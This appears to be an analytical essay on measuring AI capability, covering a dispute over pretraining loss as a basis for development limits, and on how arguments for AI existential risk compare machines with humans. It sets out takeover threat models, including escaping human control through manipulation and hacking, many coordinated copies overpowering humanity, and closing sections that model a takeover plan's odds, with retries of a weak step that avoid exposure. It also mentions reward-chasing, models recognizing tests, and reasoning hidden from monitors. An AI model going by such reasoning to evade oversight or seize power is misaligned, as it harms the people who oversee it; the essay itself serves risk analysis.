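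*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the debate, lists further practical advantages of the proposal. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do. It can give warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their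 ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made the political case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to maximize human empowerment, in the everyday sense of the word, and they see this as a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Altman added, in a statement quoted in Landymore's (2026) *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title as the proposal, objects that this amounts to having no limits. That seems hasty, since a limit that rises only after someone demonstrates adequate safeguards could still hold a company back for years, though how much it constrains anyone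 depends on who judges the safeguards.

Loss is also hard to use for setting a limit "relative to people". In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people did worse than even a small language model of the time at guessing the next token in ordinary text, so by loss alone, AI passed humans years ago. Loss can be used to judge human-level ability only after someone has observed what models with a given loss can do, as Pachocki did with mathematics. Yudkowsky responded to the data by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

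### A sevenfold acceleration

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's data for METR by fitting two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

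The steep line may simply show OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A line through the whole period would be less steep. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

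The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artifact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of text and changed tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, between models. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder guesses, so its loss per token can change even if it predicts the text just as well.

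Another worry is that recent models see more code in training, which would make a loss measured on code look too good. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked something similar for 19 models that anyone can download. The models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. This is reassuring, but the sample included none of OpenAI's frontier models.

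Changes in the pretraining loss trend haven't been matched by changes in the general capability indices. When the loss began falling faster in early 2026, METR found no matching acceleration in ECI or in its own index. Earlier, in about April 2024, the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast while OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly moving. The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little.

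In a December 5 note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. Benchmark scores reflect any benefit from this, but pretraining loss does not, because it depends only on how well the base model predicts a fixed text. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, which implies that progress has at least two dimensions: how good a model's predictions are, and how much it can accomplish with a long series of them.

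### Kaplan's reply

On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and a response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also thinks loss reflects capability far better than training compute, which several American laws use to decide which models to regulate. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

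Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below are from Kaplan's charts, as 机器之心 reports them. Lower loss is better. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

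GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. (Losses from the two companies are not comparable, because each company uses its own code.)

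Loss and capability agree on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs of OpenAI models and disagree on two, with the remaining pair tied on loss, so the table doesn't show that the two measures are unrelated. GPT-6.2 Astra is far ahead on both. As with the two generations in the earlier example, the measures agree when the differences are large but can disagree when models are fairly close.

AECI isn't a neutral way to decide who is right about the close pairs, either. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organization, Anthropic took Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. The reported comparison also uses Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. If the fear is that AI will speed up AI research, a measure that misses o3's advantage over GPT-4.5 is missing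 something important. A defender of loss could say that benchmarks favor o3 because they contain so many problems with checkable answers, which are what reinforcement learning improves most, but those problems include programming and mathematics, which matter a great deal for AI research.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. A company under a limit might change how it ends pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the test text's format drift from what its models were trained on, and the finished product could be just as good. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so raising it costs a company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product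 or lie about its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch that lie than a deliberately raised loss.

This is a serious objection to a limit that a company reports for itself. It is weaker against Pachocki's use of loss to track progress, because a company has less reason to distort a number that doesn't restrict it.

Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the average score for misaligned behavior fell as the base model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the most likely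 of the four to recognize that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

OpenAI has the opposite concern, that a base model that predicts better can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models did, but replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. The evidence on both sides is thin. Results from four models at one company aren't enough to show whether a strong base model or intensive reinforcement learning is the greater risk, and nobody has yet held one fixed while pushing the other as far as it will go.

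Ivanov's data give a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among the 19 downloadable models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variance in ECI. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, progress would continue at about half its current pace (95% range: 35% to 75%) if loss stopped improving completely. Ivanov doubts that the figures would carry over exactly, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

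### Whether a limit needs one number

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for "other measurements", so the two disagree mainly about whether loss should be the central measure.

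Neither proposal requires ranking all models in a single order. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model with a loss below 0.88 or an AECI above 145. GPT-4.5 falls under the rule because of its loss and o3 because of its AECI, while GPT-4o and o1 fall outside it. Nobody has to decide whether GPT-4.5 or o3 is more capable. The same kind of rule works with separate limits for each domain.

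Combining the two measures into one weighted average would be worse for this purpose, because a reassuring result on one measure could offset an alarming result on the other. Separate limits need no weights, but someone still has to set each limit, and every additional measure increases the chance of stopping a harmless model.

A limit also doesn't need equal steps, which helps because the size of a step on these scales means little. To apply the rule above, we only need to know which side of 145 a model is on, and any relabeling of the scale that keeps the order would move the limit along with the models. A limit on how fast capability rises does need equal steps. A rule that capability may rise by at most ten points a year would treat the step from 130 to 140 as equal to the step from 170 to 180, and the benchmarks provide no basis for that. Likewise, the fact that OpenAI's loss fell seven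 times as fast after February 2026 doesn't show that the models' abilities grew seven times as fast.

Companies can also slow down without measuring capability. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, whatever the model scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks that how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. The answers to both questions depend on how a particular company uses and supervises its AI, so even a perfect measure of general capability wouldn't be enough to answer them.

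## What comparison each risk argument uses

Limits on AI don't require a single ranking of models. The main arguments that AI could become dangerous compare AI with people, and each comparison has three parts: the domains it covers, the people AI is compared with, and the size of the gap. "Far better than every human at everything" and "somewhat better at hacking than the people who defend a power grid" differ in all three, and a machine could meet the second description without coming close to the first.

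### Superiority in general

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This means the machine is far better than every person at every intellectual activity. The comparison is dominance with a wide margin, so it doesn't require weighing different activities, such as mathematics and poetry, against each other.

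Good then points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This inference uses only one activity from the definition, designing machines, so a machine that was far better than people at that but bad at poetry could start the same process.

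The definition compares the machine with "any man," but large teams design machines. A machine that did the work of the 20 best engineers in an industry of 100,000 would far surpass each engineer but add little to the industry's total output. The argument works only if the machine outdoes the whole industry, or exists in enough copies to do so, and neither follows from the definition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument widely known. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) quote the book's definition of a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" means that a machine can qualify even if it does worse than humans in a few domains.

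A relation that allows exceptions can't always rank agents, however. Suppose "virtually all" means nine domains out of ten, and ten agents finish in the order 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 in the first domain. In each later domain, the previous winner drops to last place and the others move up one. Agent 1 then beats agent 2 in nine domains, agent 2 beats agent 3 in nine, and so on down to agent 10, which beats agent 1 in nine. Because of this cycle, the relation can't rank all ten agents, but Bostrom's argument isn't affected because it uses the relation only once, to compare a machine with humans.

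Bostrom didn't think a single number would help us predict what an AI could do. Even if we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, it might be good at little except IQ tests.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Someone driving to the airport predicts where the traffic will be and steers by choosing turns that lead to the airport. They define a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every prediction and steering problem, except those that leave little room for improvement, such as tic-tac-toe, where no machine can be much better than a careful adult. Steering resembles optimization power because it means bringing about a chosen outcome. But their definition, like Bostrom's, compares machines with humans across a long list of problems and allows a few exceptions.

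People who reject the conclusion can accept this way of comparing minds. Brundage's review of Bostrom's book quotes the economist Robin Hanson as saying that "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks. Hanson doubts that one AI project could leave everyone else behind, because innovation comes from many places at once. He disagrees about the size of the gap and who is on the other side of it, and that disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on a measure of intelligence.

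Bostrom supports the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power by comparing humans with other animals. He attributes human dominance of the Earth to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He argues that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the step to humans, without a comparable gain in power, so a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the discussion below the guide suggested that humans may owe their position to a better ability to store and pass on information, which is narrower than general intelligence. If so, even human dominance, the standard example of general superiority, may reflect superiority in one decisive domain.

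### The argument in terms of optimization power

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, avoid the word "intelligence" because people associate it with good qualities such as honesty. As an example of this association, they cite an AI researcher who suggested that machines may be more moral than humans, partly because people with higher IQs tend to commit fewer crimes. A machine that is very good at achieving its goals need not have the human traits that explain that correlation.

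Instead of intelligence, Muehlhauser and Helm write about optimization power, which they define as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. They call a machine with a great deal of it a "machine superoptimizer". Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, but they don't accept the formula for universal intelligence as a measure of optimization power. The formula covers only agents that pursue a reward signal, and Muehlhauser and Helm also want to include goals about the state of the world. It also treats the agent as separate from its environment and ignores physical limits and the resources its thinking uses.

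The argument is that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that we couldn't stop it from achieving its goals. Human values are complicated and hard to specify, so its goals could easily differ from ours, which could be disastrous. Muehlhauser and Helm compare such a machine to an enormously powerful genie that follows its instructions literally.

The first premise compares two sides in a single contest. A high average over many environments is neither necessary nor sufficient for that premise to be true. A machine with a mediocre average could still be unstoppable on Earth in the coming decades, and people might always be able to switch off a machine with a superb average. The new vocabulary no longer suggests that a powerful machine will be kind or wise, but the definition still covers far more environments than the argument needs.

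### Chalmers's two versions

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) first states his argument using a single measure of intelligence. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

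Chalmers explicitly assumes that every system has a value on this measure. AI+ requires only an order, but AI++ compares two distances and so requires at least an interval scale. The argument from AI+ to AI++ requires even more. It assumes that the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some amount and that every later system creates a successor that exceeds it by at least the same amount. To ensure that these increases add up to a large gain, Chalmers suggests treating each increase as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100, which requires a ratio scale.

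If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never reaches 22%. Chalmers rules out the second case by assuming that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth assumptions of this kind lack support. As Thorstad states the hypothesis, AI will quickly become "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than the average human. That comparison is meaningful only if intelligence can be measured on a ratio scale.

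In the second version of the argument, Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities. G is a capacity that can amplify itself, such as programming ability, and H is a capacity we care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. This version relies on three definitions, slightly simplified here.

1. G′ is a system's ability to create systems with G. Its value is the highest level of G among all the systems that it could create.
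2. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if any later system that leads another by some ratio in G leads it by at least the same ratio in G′.
3. G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G that guarantees it.

Suppose our level of G is 1 and we create a system at 1.2. Its G is 1.2 times ours, so its G′ must be at least 1.2 times ours. It can therefore create a system at 1.44, which can create one at about 1.73, and so on. After 26 generations, G has increased more than 100-fold. If the level of H that worries us requires 1,000 times our level of G, it arrives by the 38th generation. This assumes that the systems use their ability to create successors. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that they, or we, will choose not to.

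This version still puts all systems in a total order, because G has a value for every system, but it orders them by only one capacity, much as a typing test ranks everyone by typing speed. Chalmers also shows that the requirements can be weakened so that the relations need to hold only for some type of system that we could create, and only for as many generations as necessary. The argument then needs only a single line of descent in which each system has more G than its creator. Nobody has to compare these systems with any others or decide which is better overall.

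The ratios are harder to remove. Suppose we relabel the levels 1, 1.2 and 1.44 as 100, 101 and 102, and add one point for each later generation. The systems and their order stay the same, but G is no longer self-amplifying by Chalmers's definition. The first machine leads us by 1%, while the best system it can create leads the best one we can create by slightly less than 1% (102 to 101).

For an argument about danger, we can replace the ratios with a claim that doesn't depend on how the scales are labeled. The claim is that a finite series of creations, starting with us, leads to a system with enough G to guarantee a dangerous level of H. Steady proportional growth would be a reason to believe this claim, but the claim doesn't require it. Improvement at every step would not be enough to establish it, since the gains could shrink so much that the series never reaches the dangerous level.

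The other requirement is the link between G and H. Chalmers says that how far different capacities go together is a substantive open question, and warns that correlations among humans may not hold among machines. Correlations between benchmark scores are some evidence that capacities do go together in machines, but only for the kinds of model that companies have built so far. The link can also be indirect. Better designers may be no happier themselves, but they may be better at creating happy systems, which is enough for happiness to increase if they choose to create them.

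The second version also inherits a problem from Good's. The series starts with "us", which is ambiguous because machine designers work in teams. If "us" means the whole research community, the first machine has to exceed the community's combined ability, a much higher standard than exceeding the best programmer.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the classic argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They state the argument like this:

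- **Premise 1.** AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- **Premise 2.** An agent can have any goal, however intelligent it is.
- **Conclusion.** Humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he illustrates with a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The word means general intelligence in premise 1, the whole range of human abilities and more, and instrumental intelligence in premise 2, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the senses differ, the conclusion doesn't follow.

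They then try to use the same sense of intelligence in both premises. A machine with general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. Premise 2 would then need new arguments, because such a machine might reject the goal of making paperclips.

Premise 1 is hard to support with instrumental intelligence. Go programs already find excellent moves, but they are harmless because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it would win more often if there were no humans. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of these things couldn't also realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. They think it would be arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought but not the second.

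In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An agent can consider a claim without concluding that it is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. A Go program could consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, but if its utility depends only on how many games it wins, it will correctly answer that the killing in itself has no negative utility.

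Häggström uses the paperclip machine to explain why reflection needn't change a goal. A machine considering whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems can judge the change only by how many paperclips would result. It will normally find that keeping its current goal leads to more of them. An exception would be if a stronger machine offered it a huge number of paperclips for changing its goal and threatened to destroy it if it refused.

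The reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and obey. Häggström is skeptical but gives this some probability, and concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that some people can write excellent ethics papers and feel no desire to act on them. Philosophers who hold that a sincere moral judgment always motivates would accept that such people exist and deny only that their moral judgments are sincere. A machine could likewise answer moral questions perfectly without acting on its answers.

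Häggström and Dung are more convincing about goals than about the range of abilities. Being able to question its goals doesn't give a machine a motive to change them, so this ability isn't much protection. But Müller and Cannon are right that skill within a narrow task isn't enough for premise 1. Defenders of the premise have to say which abilities would put a machine out of human control. Müller and Cannon still accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

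Neither premise requires a single scale. Bostrom describes intelligence and goals as two axes, but Müller and Cannon doubt that either has only one dimension. We can restate premise 2 as the claim that almost any combination of abilities can go with almost any goal. The argument requires only a weaker claim, that a machine with the abilities in premise 1 could have goals that conflict with human survival. Häggström also treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and he uses a dominance comparison to explain "increasing an agent's intelligence": at least one dimension increases and none decreases.

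### Lists of decisive domains

Bostrom's book also contains a more specific comparison. It lists six tasks that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8* summarizes what each is for:

- **intelligence amplification**, to improve its own intelligence;
- **strategizing**, to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition;
- **social manipulation**, to win support and escape human control;
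- **hacking**, to steal computers and money and take over infrastructure;
- **technology research**, to create weapons and surveillance;
- **economic productivity**, to earn money that buys influence.

A system has one of Bostrom's "superpowers" if it is good enough at the corresponding task, judged against what others can do. For hacking, it has to be much better than security experts. For manipulation, it has to be much better at influencing people than they are at resisting. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, it has to substantially exceed the rest of civilization combined.

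Two agents can't both exceed everyone else combined, so at most one can meet Bostrom's standard for a given superpower at any time. The standard doesn't rank the others, and a ranking of individuals isn't enough to show whether an agent meets it. Suppose one machine produces 40 inventions a year, and each of the 1,000 next-best inventors produces one. The machine far outproduces each rival, but their combined output is 25 times its own. Bostrom's standard closes the gap in Good's argument, but it requires a much more capable machine.

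*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, states as a separate premise that an early superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to take control of any resources on Earth, including people. This premise doesn't mention a level of intelligence. The six superpowers are reasons to believe it, but someone could accept it for other reasons.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from a lower standard. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The systems in his argument also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gives each of the argument's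 six steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's original estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, very harmful ways | 65% |
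| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The argument compares AI with people twice. The first step compares a system with the best humans at certain tasks, and the fifth compares the power of AI systems, possibly many of them acting separately, with the power of humanity. A system could pass the first comparison without contributing to the fifth step, so the two steps have separate probabilities. Dung cites Carlsmith and Cotra for the view that an AI might overpower humanity by being superior in some strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence.

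In the post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) argues that an AI with only the abilities needed to take over the world would be as dangerous as a superintelligence, even though it would not be one in Bostrom's sense. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though there are others. In the chapter that the post summarizes, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that these capabilities could emerge at any point between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

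Sotala argues that an AI needs to be ahead only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for doing harm. This answers people who say that superintelligence is no threat because intelligence has many dimensions. How far ahead the AI must be depends on the world's defenses. The ability to design a dangerous pathogen is a smaller threat if hospitals and laboratories can detect and contain the pathogen quickly. The required level can also be quite low, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal can already cause enormous damage with ordinary human intelligence.

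The level of advantage an AI needs also depends on the outcome. Bostrom is concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. An AI that attacked and was then destroyed could have had a major strategic advantage without a decisive one.

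Carlsmith's steps must all be true for the catastrophe to happen, while any one of Sotala's routes could lead to disaster. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leading to disaster would be about 14%. Critics can weaken an argument like Carlsmith's by casting doubt on any one step, but ruling out cyberwarfare as a route to disaster leaves Sotala's other routes in place. However, if the list grows until anything that might go wrong counts as a crucial capability, the claim that AI will have one of them becomes easy to defend but gives little guidance on what to guard against.

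In one of Sotala's scenarios, the most important comparison is between AIs. Several systems have different goals, and each suspects that a rival is about to become more capable. A system may then act at once, even with only a slim chance of succeeding against people, because it expects its chances to get worse if it waits.

### Outcomes, numbers and replacement

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) centers on "prepotent" AI, meaning AI technology whose deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way humanity couldn't stop. This definition compares the technology with humanity as a whole and includes no test of intelligence, so a swarm of self-replicating machines could be prepotent even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

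Critch and Krueger name three abilities that could make a technology prepotent if it surpassed humanity's collective ability: developing technology, replicating, and handling social situations. Replication speed hardly counts as intelligence. They add that humans probably could not survive a prepotent technology unless people had designed it carefully, because humans need a narrow range of physical conditions and most large changes to the Earth would take it outside that range.

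A definition by outcome avoids disputes about how to measure minds, but it is still hard to show that a system is prepotent before deploying it, because someone has to predict what it would do and how people would respond. Whether a system is unstoppable also depends on the circumstances. The same system might be prepotent if governments don't cooperate and harmless if they do.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat humanity. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If the copies worked together against humanity, they would be like a country with a very large and skilled workforce, and they could add more copies by acquiring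 more computers.

The argument from many copies applies even if each copy only matches a typical skilled person on every task. A ranking of individual minds would then show no gap between them, and the danger comes from the number of copies, their coordination and their goals. The estimated number of copies depends on how much computing power it takes to train a model compared with running it. If running one copy for a year took 1% of the computing power used in training, the same computers could support only 100 copies.

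*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a contest between AI and humanity. People have this influence partly because these systems need them as workers, consumers, soldiers, voters and creators. If AI replaces them in more of these roles, institutions will have less need to serve them. Each replacement can make sense to the company or government that chooses it. Sotala describes a similar scenario in which organizations voluntarily hand over decisions until people depend on AI and can't easily take the decisions back.

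The relevant comparison is between an AI and the person it would replace in a particular role, taking cost into account. An AI that does 80% as much work as an employee for 20% of the cost does four times as much per dollar, so it can replace the employee despite being worse at the job. Different AIs can fill different roles, so no single system has to be broadly capable. The argument does depend on AIs replacing people widely enough, because people who remained essential in a few important roles might keep their influence.

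### When one ranking would be enough

Only Chalmers's first version assumes a measure that covers all minds. Its claim that a machine will be more intelligent than the most intelligent human needs at most a total order. The claim can be restated to say that the machine ranks above every person, which doesn't require ranking Einstein against Shakespeare or one machine against another. Other claims in the same argument need more than a total order, because they refer to distances or ratios between levels of intelligence.

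A total order isn't enough by itself to support a premise about a particular domain. Agent A ranked above agent B overall with the first set of weights but did worse in environment 2. If environment 2 were hacking, the overall ranking would put A first even though B is the better hacker. The overall ranking could replace a comparison of hacking ability only if agents that rank much higher overall are nearly always better at hacking too. A strong general factor would make this more plausible, and a single ranking would then be a useful shortcut. Karnofsky's argument also depends on the number of copies, which even a perfect ranking of individuals would leave out.

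Kelly's objection therefore counts against Chalmers's first version and against talk of AI that is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It does not count against the other arguments, though whether the leads they describe would give AI control is a separate question. The table shows the comparison each argument uses.

| Argument | Relation needed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Far better at every intellectual activity, though the explosion uses only machine design | Each individual person |
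| Bostrom's definition | Far better in nearly all domains | Humans |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Much better at nearly every prediction and steering problem with room for improvement | Each individual person |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | Able to achieve its goals despite opposition | Humanity |
| Chalmers, first version | Far higher on one measure of intelligence | The most intelligent human |
| Chalmers, second version | More of one self-amplifying capacity, which brings a dangerous one with it | Us, then each system's creator |
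| Bostrom's superpowers | Much better at a strategic task | Opponents in that task, or the rest of civilization combined |
| Carlsmith | Better at some tasks that bring power, then enough combined power to disempower people | The best humans, then humanity |
| Sotala | Above a danger threshold in one or more crucial capabilities | The world's defenses |
| Critch and Krueger | Unstoppable, with at least as large an effect on the world | Humanity |
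| Karnofsky | About equal individually, with a very large number of copies | All humans combined |
| Kulveit and colleagues | More useful for the cost, in one role after another | The people in those roles |

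## Whether strength in a few domains is enough

Bostrom, Carlsmith and Sotala all argue that a lead in a few domains could make a machine dangerous. But someone who could break into any computer would still have to know which computers mattered, keep control of them after their owners noticed, and get people to act on what the computers displayed. A lead in hacking decides the outcome only if the hacker can also do these things or find a way around them.

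### Turning one ability into others

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI with one of the six superpowers he lists could use it to get the others. A system far better than everyone else at improving AI could improve itself until it was also good at hacking and persuasion. A system that excelled only at strategy could arrange for human programmers to concentrate on improving it.

Any one ability would be enough if it led to all the rest, but some conversions are much easier than others. Money buys computing power within days, while a system that relies on persuasion to get a new weapon has to find people who can build one. Conversion also takes time, during which others can notice or make the same improvements.

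Hanson examined a similar plan in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without dominating any industry.

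Hanson argues that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the people designing the next ones. On either account, Engelbart's head start in one important technology was not enough. Bostrom's most direct route therefore depends on a system that can do nearly all the work of improving itself, including the tedious parts.

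### The weakest step

Suppose a plan has five steps, all of them necessary. A system has a 95% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing the fifth. If the chances are independent, the plan succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08.

The system's average success rate over the five steps is 78%, which makes it look much more dangerous than it is. Perfecting the four strong steps would raise the plan's chance of success to only 10%, whereas improving the weak step to 50% would raise that chance to 41%.

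Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* quotes Anthropic's observation that even a self-improving AI could not speed up learning what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before a constitution allows it. If a plan includes such a step, its opponents have that same time to respond.

But a system may be able to try the weak step again. Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of completing the step from 10% to 65%, and its chance of completing the plan to 53%. This works only if failed attempts do little harm. If each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of exposing the whole plan, even an unlimited number of attempts gives only a 36% chance of completing the step and a 29% chance of completing the plan.

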